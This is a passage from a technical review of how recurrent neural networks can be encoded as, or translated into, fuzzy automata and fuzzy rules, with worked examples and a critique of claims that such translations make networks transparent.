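A second problem seems to arise when two active states trade places. If state A leads only to B and B leads only to A, each unit receives a positive signal from the other and a negative one from itself. If their degrees are equal, the signals cancel and both units switch off, whatever the value of H. The proof takes its two worst cases from earlier work on ordinary automata, where this exchange can't happen because only one state is active at a time. The guarantee therefore looks safest for automata whose degrees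 are fairly similar and whose active states never swap.

### The simulations

Giles and colleagues tested the construction on a random automaton with two symbols and 100 states after ambiguities were removed. They drew the transition degrees from the range between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The network then read 100 random strings of 100 symbols each in a free-running test, always continuing from its own earlier outputs. At every step, Giles and colleagues compared each unit's output with its ideal value, making a million comparisons for each value of H.

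They report results for six values of H between 6.0 and 9.75. The errors shrank gradually over most of this range, and then the network abruptly became stable, apparently around 9.7. The theory predicts such a sudden change, because the two stable resting values appear all at once when H passes a critical value.

Omlin and colleagues had found nearly the same threshold for their earlier encoding, which uses crisp states (either fully active or inactive). They built six random automata with 100 states each and again used 100 strings of 100 symbols. The average error fell exponentially as H grew, and all six networks were stable at about H = 9.8.

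These results support the general argument about H, but the 1999 simulation is harder to reconcile with the unit function. In a random automaton with degrees across the whole range, a weakly active state should often have to switch on a unit with a high ceiling, and the formula handles that case badly. Perhaps the simulated network scaled its signals differently. An independent replication would be useful, especially since the simulation covers only one automaton.

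### What training finds instead

The construction shows that a recurrent network can have one named fuzzy state per unit. Training wouldn't necessarily produce such a network, and Omlin and colleagues explicitly did not claim that it would produce their own encoding.

Training could instead find a network that represents an ordinary automaton, which is in only one state at a time. Every fuzzy automaton has an ordinary equivalent that assigns every string the correct degree. The pump monitor needs only four such states: the start, "normal 0.6", "leaking 0.8 and blocked 0.5", and "normal 0.6 and blocked 0.5". In an example from Omlin and colleagues, four fuzzy states become seven crisp ones. A network can represent each crisp state with a unit that is either on or off, and store the degrees in the weights to a final output unit. This network produces fuzzy outputs from crisp internal states,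 but it is harder to read because one unit can stand for a combination of conditions.

According to Giles and colleagues, this form appeared when researchers at the University of Granada trained recurrent networks on strings with fuzzy labels. The networks had a separate output unit for each degree in the training data, and the unit with the highest output gave the answer. The networks developed crisp internal states. In *Fuzzy automaton induction using neural network*, Blanco, Delgado and Pegalajar (2001) later described also extracting a deterministic version of the fuzzy automaton from a trained network.

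It is not very surprising that training tends to produce crisp states. The examples specify only the degree of a whole string, and both kinds of memory can produce it. Omlin and colleagues point out that it can be very difficult to train a logistic unit to output a value well away from 0 and 1. A memory made of such values would be harder to learn than one made of units that are on or off.

Still, the evidence is limited. The Granada researchers gave each degree its own output unit, which turned a fuzzy problem into a classification problem and may itself have favoured crisp states. They also identified the states with methods for extracting ordinary automata from networks, which are designed to find separate states.

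Blanco, Delgado and Pegalajar (1998), from the same group, provide a counterexample in *Fuzzy grammatical inference using neural network*. They trained a network built from fuzzy operations and found the automaton's fuzzy transitions in its weights. So training can find a fuzzy automaton if the network's design already favors one. Giles and colleagues suggested that training could adjust the ceilings θ just as it adjusts weights, but they left open whether this would work and whether anyone could read the result. Their paper gives a fuzzy design for ordinary recurrent units, but training is not yet known to find it.

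Trained networks also lack the guarantee of stability. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that networks trained to imitate ordinary automata can perform worse on long strings, and attribute this to unstable internal states. However, Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, had already obtained some trained networks that recognized strings of any length correctly.

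Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained small networks to recognize simple patterns in strings of at most 100 symbols, then tested them on strings of a million. A standard LSTM began to make mistakes after roughly 300,000 symbols on one task, and much earlier on another that required it to remember the first symbol throughout. For many purposes, 300,000 symbols would be enough, but a user could not have predicted the limit from the network's performance on short strings.

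Simple recurrent networks that Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained with random noise inside their units made no mistakes on the long strings. The noise pushed the units towards their extreme values, where small disturbances have little effect, and the states became crisp. Without noise, a typical unit took values across its whole range, so training does not automatically produce crisp states either. They appeared in this experiment because noise made in-between values unreliable, which is a problem for a fuzzy memory because it has to store such values. A unit with an ordinary squashing function keeps its state over a long sequence most reliably at one of its two extremes.

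Later designs avoid the problem by building the automaton into the trainable network. In *DeepDFA* (2024), the hidden state is a list with one entry per automaton state, and training adjusts tables of transitions between them. A "temperature" setting controls how close each transition is to all-or-nothing. The result is readable by design, but its entries are probabilities instead of fuzzy degrees. *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on the same approach, compares it with FuzzyDFA, a fuzzy method whose automaton is not learnable. Fuzzy logic is still used for rules about sequences, as in *Time to Reason* (2026), but there a person supplies the rule, and training only teaches a network to recognize the symbols in images.

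## Translating each neuron exactly into a fuzzy rule

Giles and colleagues started from rules and calculated the weights. Researchers at the University of Granada instead started from a trained network and rewrote each neuron as a fuzzy rule that gives the same output for every input. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) introduced the method in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* for feedforward networks, which have no memory, and concluded that people should no longer see such networks as black boxes. The rules are guaranteed to be faithful to the network as long as nobody rounds the weights, but it is much less clear that anyone can read them.

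### A logistic neuron multiplies odds

The translation depends on one property of the logistic function s. If a statement is true to degree a, let its odds be a/(1 − a). A degree of 0.5 then has odds of 1, and a degree of 0.8 has odds of 4. The logistic function turns any number u into a degree with odds e^u:

s(u) / (1 − s(u)) = e^u

Since e^(u+v) = e^u · e^v, adding two numbers before applying s multiplies their odds. Now let a = s(u) and b = s(v). The degree whose odds are the product of the odds of a and b is

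a i-or b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

and therefore s(u + v) = s(u) i-or s(v). This operator is the interactive-or, or i-or for short. Benítez and colleagues derived it from a more general idea that they call f-duality, in which an operation on the inputs of a function f has a counterpart on its outputs. The interactive-or is the counterpart of addition when f is the logistic function. Like addition, it gives the same result in any order, so it works for any number of inputs.

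The name "i-or" is a little misleading, because the operator only sometimes acts as an "or". *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks* (Mantas, Puche and Mantas, 2006) describes three kinds of behaviour. Two degrees below 0.5 give a result lower than either, as in an "and", so 0.3 i-or 0.3 is about 0.16. Two degrees above 0.5 give a result higher than either, so 0.7 i-or 0.7 is about 0.84. A degree below 0.5 and one above it offset each other, so 0.3 i-or 0.7 is exactly 0.5. Combining any degree with 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

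Mantas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a buyer who rates a car's safety, comfort and other features. Combining the ratings with an ordinary fuzzy "and" gives the car a low overall rating if one feature is bad, however good the rest are, while an ordinary "or" gives it a high rating if just one feature is good. The interactive-or lets good features make up for bad ones, which is closer to how people weigh evidence. *A Study of Associative Evidential Reasoning* (2013) arrives at the same operator as a way of combining evidence, and identifies it as the formula for adding velocities in relativity, rescaled to the range from 0 to 1.

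### From weights to conditions

Take a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b. The identity splits it into separate pieces:

s(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) = s(w₁x₁) i-or … i-or s(wₙxₙ) i-or s(b)

Each piece s(wx) depends on only one input, so it can serve as the membership function of a fuzzy set. For a positive weight, membership rises with x and reaches about 0.9 at x = 2.2/w, because s(2.2) is about 0.9. Benítez and colleagues therefore describe the set as "x is greater than approximately 2.2/w". For a negative weight, the condition becomes "x is not greater than approximately 2.2/|w|", since s(−u) = 1 − s(u). The bias has no input, so it becomes a default degree of truth s(b), the neuron's output when all its inputs are zero.

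Unit A from the first section has weight 4 on its own previous output, weight 1 on x and a bias of −3. It is exactly equivalent to the rule that A is on to the degree that "A's previous output is greater than approximately 0.55 i-or x is greater than approximately 2.2", with a default of about 0.05. Suppose that x = 1 and the previous output was 0.1. The two conditions hold to degrees 0.60 and 0.73, or odds of 1.49 and 2.72, and the default has odds of 0.050. The product of the three odds is 0.20, which corresponds to a degree of 0.17, exactly what the neuron computes.

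In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron becomes one rule, whose conclusion is the weight connecting that neuron to the output. These are TSK rules with constant conclusions, except that the system sums each rule's firing strength times its conclusion without dividing by the total firing strength.

*A generic fuzzy aggregation operator* (Mantas, 2008) defines the operator from whatever activation function the network uses, so the logistic function isn't essential. The paper also uses the operator to put rules into a network, including rules with hedges, which are words like "very" that strengthen or weaken a condition.

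### A condition that every flower meets

An exact rule can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a network that sorts irises into species gives sepal width, in centimetres, a weight of −0.016. The translation turns this weight into the condition "sepal width is not greater than approximately 137.5", since 2.2/0.016 = 137.5. In the Iris data, a standard set of measurements from three species, the sepals are between 2 and 4.4 centimetres wide, so every flower meets the condition.

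Because the weight is close to zero, a sepal 3 centimetres wide meets the condition only to degree s(−0.048), or about 0.49. A person would call the condition clearly true, but in the rule it is almost neutral, so the best translation would be "ignore the sepal width". Fuzzy sets of this kind all have a membership of 0.5 at x = 0, so a value far below the threshold counts as undecided rather than false.

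The threshold also depends partly on convention. Mantas and colleagues later used a membership of 0.75 instead of 0.9 to choose the number in a condition. For the same weight, this would give "approximately 69" without changing what the rule computes.

Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules*, set out to repair such conditions by fitting them to the range of each input. To keep the translation exact, they also had to change the operator. For example, suppose we make every membership function 50 times steeper by replacing s(wx) with s(50wx). The iris condition becomes "sepal width is not greater than approximately 2.75", which is true of some flowers and false of others. But the steeper functions raise the odds of each condition to the 50th power, so the new operator has to multiply the odds and then take the 50th root.

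This makes the condition easier to understand but the operator harder to understand. A sepal 3 centimetres wide now meets the condition to degree 0.08, which looks like strong evidence, but the 50th root then reduces that evidence to almost nothing. A reader can at least tell from the absurdly high threshold of 137.5 that sepal width hardly matters. The same steepening factor would also lower the threshold for an input with weight 1 from 2.2 to 0.044, so one factor may not suit every input.

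An exact translation is as accurate as the network. Suppose a network diagnoses a disease from nine measurements and classifies 98% of its training cases correctly. Each rule then has nine conditions, and the rules must classify the same percentage of those cases correctly. That percentage doesn't show how accurate the rules would be on new patients or whether they are readable. A doctor could examine nine conditions one at a time, but to predict the output would still have to combine nine degrees of truth with an unfamiliar operator for every rule.

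In larger networks, the rules become too numerous and long to follow. Mantas and colleagues, whose group developed the method, note that m hidden neurons with n inputs each give m × n conditions, and they consider such a system difficult to understand. The recurrent layer described in the first section, with 600 units and 600 inputs, would need 600 rules with 1,200 conditions each. With one default per rule, that makes 720,600 numbers, exactly as many as in the original layer. Mantas and colleagues write that exact methods in general give the "same comprehension, but with other words".

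One proposed translation, for networks that sort inputs into two classes, always has two rules. The rules' conditions depend on how similar the input is to each hidden neuron's list of weights, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Another exact method needs a rule for every combination of the m hidden neurons, or 2^m rules.

Mantas and colleagues tested their version on diabetes data. A network with two hidden neurons classified 80.21% of 192 test cases correctly. One neuron's weights served as a prototype of a person with diabetes, with high blood glucose, a high body mass index and a high family-history score, and the other's as a prototype of a person without it, with high insulin and low age. Mantas and colleagues found these prototypes intuitively correct.

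Most of that interpretation, however, comes from looking directly at the weights, which is feasible with eight inputs and two neurons. The rules themselves are odd. One counts an input as similar to the first prototype when their cosine is greater than about −0.2, which allows an angle of about 100 degrees, although few people would call two directions similar if they were more than 90 degrees apart.

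The threshold also depends on a steepness constant k, which Mantas and colleagues set to 50. By their formula, raising k to 500 would move the threshold to about −0.3. The rules reproduce the network's output of 1 or −1 exactly only as k approaches infinity, so raising k for a closer match moves the threshold even further from the ordinary meaning of "similar".

### Reading an automaton from the neurons

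Mantas (2019) applied the neuron-by-neuron approach to recurrent networks that had learned to recognize regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognize, such as all strings with an even number of 1s. Mantas aimed to recover an automaton from each trained network.

Most methods for extracting an automaton from a recurrent network work by sampling it. The 2024 paper *DeepDFA* describes three of them. One uses the L* learning algorithm to query the network and build an automaton from its outputs. Another groups the hidden states that occur when the network processes strings. The third arranges strings in a tree by their shared beginnings, then merges nodes whose hidden states are close. In all three, the automaton depends on which strings the method tried or which states it treated as close.

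Mantas describes what each neuron does in fuzzy terms and reads the automaton's transitions directly from these descriptions, without searching the space of neuron outputs. He starts at the initial state, works out where each symbol leads, and repeats this for every new state. The conditions in his rules use the same inputs as the neurons, which he considers more intuitive.

A small invented network shows how such a reading can work. Let x be 1 when a pump's pressure gauge reports a drop and 0 when the pressure is steady. The network has two units, A and B, and updates them like this:

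next A = s(20x − 10)

next B = s(20x + 20A + 40B − 30)

The rule for A has one condition and a default close to zero, so A is on exactly when the latest reading was a drop. The rule for B has three conditions, "x is greater than approximately 0.11", "A is greater than approximately 0.11" and "B is greater than approximately 0.055", with a default of about 10^−13. The logic is not visible in these thresholds, so a person has to try the combinations to find it. B comes on if x and A are both on, because the weighted sum is then at least 10, but not if only one of them is on. Once B is on, it stays on. The rule for B is therefore equivalent to "(x and A) or B", and B being on means that there have been two drops in a row at some point.

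With both units off at the start, following the rules gives the whole automaton:

| Current state | After "steady" | After "drop" |
|---|---|---|
| A off, B off | A off, B off | A on, B off |
| A on, B off | A off, B off | A on, B on |
| A on, B on | A off, B on | A on, B on |
| A off, B on | A off, B on | A on, B on |

If only the alarm in B matters, the last two states are equivalent and the automaton needs only three states. This procedure is especially useful for larger networks because it visits only the states they can reach. Ten units have 1,024 on/off combinations, but a network that has learned a simple language may use only a few of them.

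The table is accurate because both units stay within 0.0001 of fully on or fully off. If B settled at 0.6, the automaton would have no state for it. Someone would have to decide whether 0.6 counts as on, and that choice could matter many symbols later. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that units trained without noise often take such in-between values, even when the task is a regular language. Mantas illustrates his technique with several examples, which show that it can work but not how often it would work on networks not chosen as examples.

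### Two neurons with the same reading

Even when a neuron has a simple logical reading, the reading can be wrong about its memory. Consider a single recurrent unit whose previous output is h and whose next output is s(4x + 4h − 6). For inputs of 0 and 1, it gives:

- 0.88 if x and h are both 1;
- 0.12 if only one of them is 1;
- 0.002 if both are 0.

The neuron is most obviously read as "x and h", but the exact rule is harder to recognize as an "and" because its conditions can never count against the conclusion. Both "x is greater than approximately 0.55" and "h is greater than approximately 0.55" have degree 0.5 when the inputs are 0. Only the default of 0.002 counts against the conclusion, and both conditions must be strong to overcome it.

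*A Study of Associative Evidential Reasoning* suggests a more natural way to divide the same calculation. It allows any degree to be neutral, not just 0.5. For example, if a disease has an overall probability of 0.001, a finding that by itself raises the probability to 0.5 is strong evidence, yet the ordinary interactive-or treats 0.5 as neutral. For the neuron, the neutral degree can be the default, 0.002. Then x and h each support the conclusion to degree 0.12 on their own. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds of the default gives the odds for a degree of 0.88, as before. This version is just as exact, and it makes it easy to see what each input would do by itself.

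Neither version shows what happens over time. If x stays at 1 and h starts at 1, "x and h" should stay true forever. The table compares the unit with a second one, s(8x + 8h − 12), which also reads as "x and h".

| Weights and starting value, with x = 1 throughout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights of 4, h starts at 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| weights of 4, h starts at 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
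| weights of 8, h starts at 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| weights of 8, h starts at 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With weights of 4, both runs drift towards 0.5, so the unit gradually loses the information about whether h was ever true. Weights of 8 preserve that information, so a high value means that x has been 1 at every step so far. If x drops to 0, the unit falls to about 0.02 and stays low even after x returns to 1.

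The difference comes from feedback. When x = 1, both units can rest at 0.5. Near 0.5, each step multiplies a unit's distance from 0.5 by w/4, where w is the weight on h. Small distances shrink if w is 4 or less, but if w is greater than 4 they grow until the unit settles near 0 or 1. The first unit forgets so slowly because its weight is exactly 4. The same calculation explains why a unit in Giles and colleagues' network lost its two stable values at H = 3 but kept them at H = 10.

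A person who compared only the wording of the two rules would be unlikely to notice this. The threshold is 0.55 for the unit that forgets and 0.275 for the unit that remembers, but "greater than approximately 0.275" doesn't suggest a permanent memory. Adding the resting values to each rule as a note, such as "with x on, stays near 0.02 or 0.98", would work well for a unit that feeds back only to itself. When many units feed into one another, however, the resting values depend on the whole network and can't be determined from any single rule.

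### What carries over to gated units

The Granada translation was designed for ordinary neurons, but part of it also applies to LSTMs and GRUs. The derivation below uses the standard formulas for these units and was not tested in the Granada papers.

Each gate of an LSTM is a logistic neuron, so the interactive-or describes it exactly. The conditions are slightly easier to read than before because an LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so a negative previous output gives a degree below 0.5 and counts as evidence against the conclusion. The new content g comes from a tanh neuron. Since tanh(u) = 2s(2u) − 1, the same translation works after rescaling. On the scale from −1 to 1, the interactive-or becomes the relativistic formula for adding velocities, (a + b)/(1 + ab).

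The memory cell is the difficult part. Its update is

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

where f is the gate for keeping old content and i is the gate for writing new content. The interactive-or has no equivalent for these products. The cell's value isn't a degree of truth either, because it has no upper limit. If both gates are fully open and g stays close to 1, the cell grows by about 1 at every step.

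One can still give the cell a logical reading by treating its value as evidence. Let p = s(2c), which always lies between 0 and 1 and has odds of e^(2c). In terms of odds, the update becomes

odds of new p = (odds of old p)^f × (e^(2g))^i

The gates now act as exponents on the odds. When f = 1, the cell keeps all its old evidence. When f = 0.5, it takes the square root of the old odds, so a degree of 0.9 (odds of 9) drops to 0.75 (odds of 3). When f = 0, the old evidence disappears and the degree returns to 0.5 unless new content moves it. A person could read this as holding the earlier belief less firmly and adding the new evidence.

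This reading is exact, but the degree p obscures differences between large cell values. Cells with values of 5 and 10 both have degrees above 0.9999. If f stays at 0.9 and no new content arrives, the first cell's degree falls below 0.9 after 15 steps and the second's after 21. For a cell that keeps count of something, like the one Karpathy and colleagues found tracking its position in a line of text, a degree of truth is the wrong kind of description because the cell's meaning is the count itself. The output gate adds another product, since the hidden state is that gate times tanh(c).

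GRUs are easier to translate because they have no separate cell. If z is the gate that blends the old state with the candidate, the new state is

h(t) = (1 − z) · h(t−1) + z · candidate

A GRU's state update is exactly a TSK system with two rules, "if z is on, the next state is the candidate" and "if z is off, the next state is the old state". The firing strengths z and 1 − z always add up to 1, and a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays in that range. The reset gate complicates the translation because it multiplies the old state before the candidate's neuron receives it. The candidate's conditions therefore involve products such as "this gate times that unit's previous output", which are harder to put into words.

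The two blending rules are short, but they refer to a gate and a candidate that need their own rules. In a layer with 600 units and 600 inputs, each unit has three neurons to translate, one for each of its two gates and one for the candidate, and each neuron has 1,200 conditions.

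## A rule base for every combination of unit states

The Granada translation gives each neuron a single rule, but that rule joins its conditions with an operator that few people know. In *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, Kolman and Margaliot (2005) found an equally exact translation for feedforward networks that needs only the ordinary fuzzy "and" and a weighted average. But it requires a separate rule for every combination of on and off hidden neurons, so they called it the all-permutations fuzzy rule base. They later used it to turn trained recurrent networks into rules and to build recurrent networks from rules.

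### Two rules that make a tanh

Take one input x, a positive number k and two constants, a₀ and a₁. The smallest rule base of this kind is:

- If x is about k, then f = a₀ + a₁.
- If x is about −k, then f = a₀ − a₁.

"About k" is a bell-shaped fuzzy set with centre k and variance k, so its membership function is exp(−(x − k)²/(2k)). Multiplying out the squares gives

membership in "about k" = e^x · exp(−(x² + k²)/(2k))

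membership in "about −k" = e^(−x) · exp(−(x² + k²)/(2k))

The last factor is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the system takes the weighted average of its two conclusions:

f = ((a₀ + a₁)e^x + (a₀ − a₁)e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) = a₀ + a₁ tanh(x)

The result is exact for every x. Kolman and Margaliot call their rules Mamdani-type, but a Mamdani rule whose concluding set contains a single number works just like a TSK rule with that number as its conclusion.

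The formula no longer contains k. With k = 1, an input of 1 is "about k" to degree 1 and "about −k" to degree 0.14. With k = 5, the degrees are 0.20 and 0.03. The first degree is 7.4 times the second in both cases, so the output is tanh(1), or 0.76, for both values of k. Rules written with "about 5" and rules written with "about 1" therefore describe the same system, and a reader who takes the number literally will misread them. It is safer to read the two sets as "on" and "off".

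### From two rules to 2^m

With m inputs, the rule base has one rule for every combination of on and off inputs. Each rule's conclusion is a₀ plus aᵢ for every input i that is on, minus aᵢ for every input i that is off. Two inputs give four rules, with the conclusions a₀ + a₁ + a₂, a₀ + a₁ − a₂, a₀ − a₁ + a₂ and a₀ − a₁ − a₂.

If "and" means multiplication, each rule's share of the total firing strength is a product with one factor per input. The factor is s(2xᵢ) if the rule requires input i to be on, and 1 − s(2xᵢ) if it requires it to be off. These are the probabilities of m independent coin tosses with biased coins, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The output is therefore

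f = a₀ + a₁ tanh(x₁) + … + aₘ tanh(xₘ)

A network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons computes exactly this if xᵢ is the weighted sum that reaches hidden neuron i and aᵢ is the weight from that neuron to the output. The same is true of logistic neurons, because they are rescaled tanh neurons. Kolman and Margaliot also state the converse in their book *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009), that every standard artificial neural network has an equivalent rule base of this kind. Duenyas and Margaliot extended the equivalence to certain support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in *Knowledge extraction from support vector machines* (2015).

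With one rule for every combination of unit states, ten hidden neurons require 1,024 rules, while the method of Benítez and colleagues would need ten. Each condition here also concerns a weighted sum of all the inputs, rather than a single input as in their method, so a reader has to work out what neuron 3 stands for before "neuron 3 is on" makes sense.

### Rules for a network with feedback

*Extracting symbolic knowledge from recurrent neural networks* (Kolman and Margaliot, 2009) uses the same equivalence to explain a recurrent network. The equivalence applies because a recurrent unit's weighted sum at each step adds squashed values from the previous step to the current input and a bias. The rules therefore describe how each unit's next sum depends on which units were on.

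A small invented network shows how an extraction can go. It reads a pump's pressure gauge, with x = 1 for a drop and x = −1 for a steady reading. It has two tanh units, A and B, whose outputs lie between −1 (off) and 1 (on). Before squashing, their next sums are

sum for A = 3x + 0.1A + 0.2B + 0.1

sum for B = 2x + 2.2A + 0.3B − 2

where A and B on the right are the previous outputs. The table gives the four rules for B. Its last column shows how much each rule contributes if the previous sums were 1 for A and −0.5 for B.

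| If … | then B's sum after a drop is | and after a steady reading | Share of firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A was on and B was on | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.237 |
| A was on and B was off | 1.9 | −2.1 | 0.644 |
| A was off and B was on | −1.9 | −5.9 | 0.032 |
| A was off and B was off | −2.5 | −6.5 | 0.087 |

After a drop, the weighted average is 1.54. The network computes the same number from 2.2 tanh(1) + 0.3 tanh(−0.5), because the input and the bias cancel.

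The rules so far are exact, but they are no shorter than the network, and they quickly become much longer as units are added. Even though all units can share one list of combinations, the list for a layer of 600 units would need 2^600 entries, or about 4 × 10^180.

### Where exactness ends

Kolman and Margaliot devote a chapter to rule simplification, between the equivalence and knowledge extraction. The order matters because the equivalence produces rules that are exact but too numerous to read, and each simplification that makes them readable can reduce accuracy.

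The shares of firing strength always add up to 1, which makes the damage easy to limit. If a simplification changes no conclusion by more than some amount, it can't change the output by more than that amount either. There are several ways to use this fact:

- Dropping the term aᵢ tanh(xᵢ) halves the number of rules and changes the output by at most the size of aᵢ.
- If unit i is always on in practice, its term is nearly constant. Replacing it with aᵢ also halves the number of rules, and the error is even smaller.
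- If two conclusions both lie far below zero, the next squashing makes them almost equal. Sums of −2.5 and −6.5 give outputs of −0.987 and −1.000, so one rule that concludes "off" can replace both.

In the pump network, removing 0.3B from the sum for B leaves two rules. If A was on, the sum is 2.2 after a pressure drop and −1.8 after a steady reading. If A was off, the sum is −2.2 after a pressure drop and −6.2 after a steady reading. So B comes on only if the pressure drops and A was already on. Removing 0.1A and 0.2B from the sum for A changes it by at most 0.3. The sum is then 3.1 after a pressure drop and −2.9 after a steady reading, whatever happened earlier.

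A person can now describe both units in words. Unit A is on if the latest reading was a drop, and unit B is on if the latest two readings were drops.

The simplified rules don't give the exact outputs, but from the second step on they give the correct on/off state of every unit, for sequences of any length. The sum for A is always at least 2.6 away from zero, so A's output is within about 0.011 of 1 or −1. This small difference can change the sum for B by at most about 0.024. Even with the 0.3 from the dropped term added, the error is far smaller than 1.8, the smallest distance between zero and any simplified sum for B.

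The same reasoning is weaker for a larger network because the errors from dropped terms can add up. Dropping 500 weights of 0.05 each could shift a sum by as much as 25, which is enough to reverse the output of almost any unit. The usual error would be much smaller, around 1 if the signs were random, but this is only an estimate and does not guarantee that the rules match the network. A small weight can also decide the outcome when the other terms nearly cancel, so it is not safe to judge a term by its size alone.

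Simplification also depends on units being clearly on or off. If ten units all have sums near zero, all 1,024 rules fire to almost the same degree, about 0.001 each. Their average is still exact, but no single rule helps explain what the network is doing. This could well happen in practice, given the in-between values that Oliva and Lago-Fernández found.

### Does the network become a white box?

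Kolman and Margaliot (2009) start from the claim that fuzzy rule bases are "white-boxes" because people can easily understand, verify and refine them. If a recurrent network is mathematically equivalent to a fuzzy rule base, it would seem to be a white box as well.

I don't think anyone should accept that step without looking at the size of the rule base.

Fuzzy rules came to be seen as transparent because people wrote small sets of them in words they had chosen. A list of 1,024 rules about weighted sums has little in common with those sets. The equivalence between the network and its rule base is as good a reason to call some fuzzy rule bases black boxes as it is to call the network transparent.

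The 1,024 rules are simpler than their number suggests, because every conclusion is calculated by starting with a₀ and adding or subtracting each aᵢ depending on whether unit i is on. However, this calculation only restates the network's weights. The translation also proves that describing units as "on" and "off" can be exact even when their states are somewhere in between. It provides a starting point for simplification, which has to supply most of the readability.

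The demonstrations are small. The extraction study uses a recurrent network trained to recognize a formal language, a set of strings defined by precise rules. In the earlier *Knowledge Extraction from Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base*, Kolman and Margaliot (2005) extracted rules from a feedforward network that recognizes the digits on an LED display, and described the result as "symbolic and comprehensible". A digit on such a display usually has seven segments, which allow only 128 patterns.

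The right answer is known for tasks like these, so anyone can check whether the extracted rules make sense. But a person who already knows the language also knows what to look for in the units, and may find a good label for a unit they could not otherwise have interpreted. Formal languages also suit units that are either on or off. Reducing a running tally, like the one Maheswaranathan and colleagues found, to "on" and "off" would lose most of its information.

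### Writing the rules first

The size of the rule base is less of a problem if a person writes the rules and then derives the network from them. Kolman and Margaliot (2008) proposed two ways to do this in *A New Approach to Knowledge-Based Design of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They did so because, even when engineers know something about how to solve a problem, it is not at all obvious which recurrent network would solve it.

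In the direct approach, the designer states what the network should do as one set of rules for each subnetwork, then turns each set into an all-permutations rule base, whose conclusions determine the weights. For example, suppose a unit should come on only if A and B were both on. The designer can let its sum be 2 if both were on, −2 if only one was, and −6 if neither was. These conclusions give a bias of a₀ = −2 and weights of a₁ = a₂ = 2.

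The other three conclusions determine the −6, because in a two-input rule base of this form, the conclusions for "both on" and "both off" must have the same total as the other two. This constraint is harmless here, since −2 and −6 both mean "off" after squashing. But it rules out a unit that comes on if exactly one of A and B was on, because one total would have to be positive and the other negative.

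A network needs exclusive-or to recognize strings with an even number of drops, because each drop must reverse its memory and each steady reading must leave it unchanged. Several rule sets together can compute this operation, although a single one can't. The designer can build one unit for "a drop arrives and the memory was off", another for "no drop arrives and the memory was on", and a third that comes on if either of them is on.

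In the other, modular approach, the designer first uses the direct approach to build a library of simple recurrent networks, such as counters and comparators, verifies that each one is correct, and then combines them into larger networks. Kolman and Margaliot used their methods to design networks for both regular and nonregular languages. The nonregular ones go beyond the encoding by Giles and colleagues, which covers only finite automata. A standard example of a nonregular language is the set of all strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No finite automaton can recognize it, because the number of a's to remember has no limit.

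Counters are a good test of how far readability and verification reach. Consider an invented counter that should add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b, using a tanh unit. Since tanh is almost a straight line near zero, the update

next count = 100 tanh(count/100) + change

is nearly right for small counts. Its two exact rules are "if count/100 is on, the next count is 100 plus the change" and "if count/100 is off, the next count is −100 plus the change". At a count of 3, the rules have shares of about 0.515 and 0.485, and their conclusions average out to almost exactly 3 plus the change. Both rules are short and correct, yet hardly anyone would recognize them as counting.

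The counter also loses a little of its count at every step. After ten a's and ten b's it is at −0.16, so a comparator that accepts anything within 0.5 of zero gives the right answer. After twenty of each it is at about −2.1, and the same comparator wrongly rejects the string. Replacing 100 with 1,000 extends the reliable range to about forty of each, and the rules' conclusions become 1,000 and −1,000. A linear unit would count exactly, within the limits of the computer's number format, but "add the change to the count" is already readable without fuzzy rules.

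Verifying a module like this one helps only if the finished network keeps the module within the range the designer checked. A designer can often guarantee this for a regular language, because each unit only has to stay on or off. For a nonregular language, the designer also has to state the longest string on which the network should work.

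## Recurrent fuzzy networks trained from data

Kolman and Margaliot needed either a trained network to translate or a person to write the rules. Other researchers have a program learn the rules from examples and use the rule base itself as the model. They call this model a recurrent fuzzy neural network because the program adjusts the rules with the same gradient method used to train neural networks.

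The rules in a recurrent fuzzy network are the model itself, so they represent it faithfully, but they can be hard to read. Training determines what the fuzzy sets mean, and the feedback adds conditions about the past that may have no name. How hard the rules are to read depends largely on where the feedback enters them.

### A fuzzy set that depends on its own past

Lee and Teng (2000), in *Identification and Control of Dynamic Systems Using Recurrent Fuzzy Neural Networks*, put the feedback inside the membership functions. Each fuzzy set receives the current input plus its own previous membership degree, multiplied by a feedback weight θ. With the bell-shaped function from the first section, the degree at step t is

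A(t) = exp(−(x(t) + θA(t−1) − c)² / (2d²))

The rest of the system has no memory. The output is the sum of each rule's firing strength times its conclusion. Konsoulas's *Recurrent Fuzzy Neural Network (RFNN) Library for Simulink*, a software version of the design, lists four groups of adjustable numbers: the fuzzy sets' centres, widths and feedback weights, and the rules' conclusions.

The recurrent unit here is a fuzzy set. Feedback moves its centre from c to c − θA(t−1), although one might read the unit as "the level is high, taking into account whether it was high a moment ago". Suppose that "high" has centre 0.8, width 0.2 and feedback weight θ = 0.3. After a fully high reading, the centre moves to 0.5. The table shows the degree to which a constant level counts as high when the unit starts with no memory.

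| Level | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

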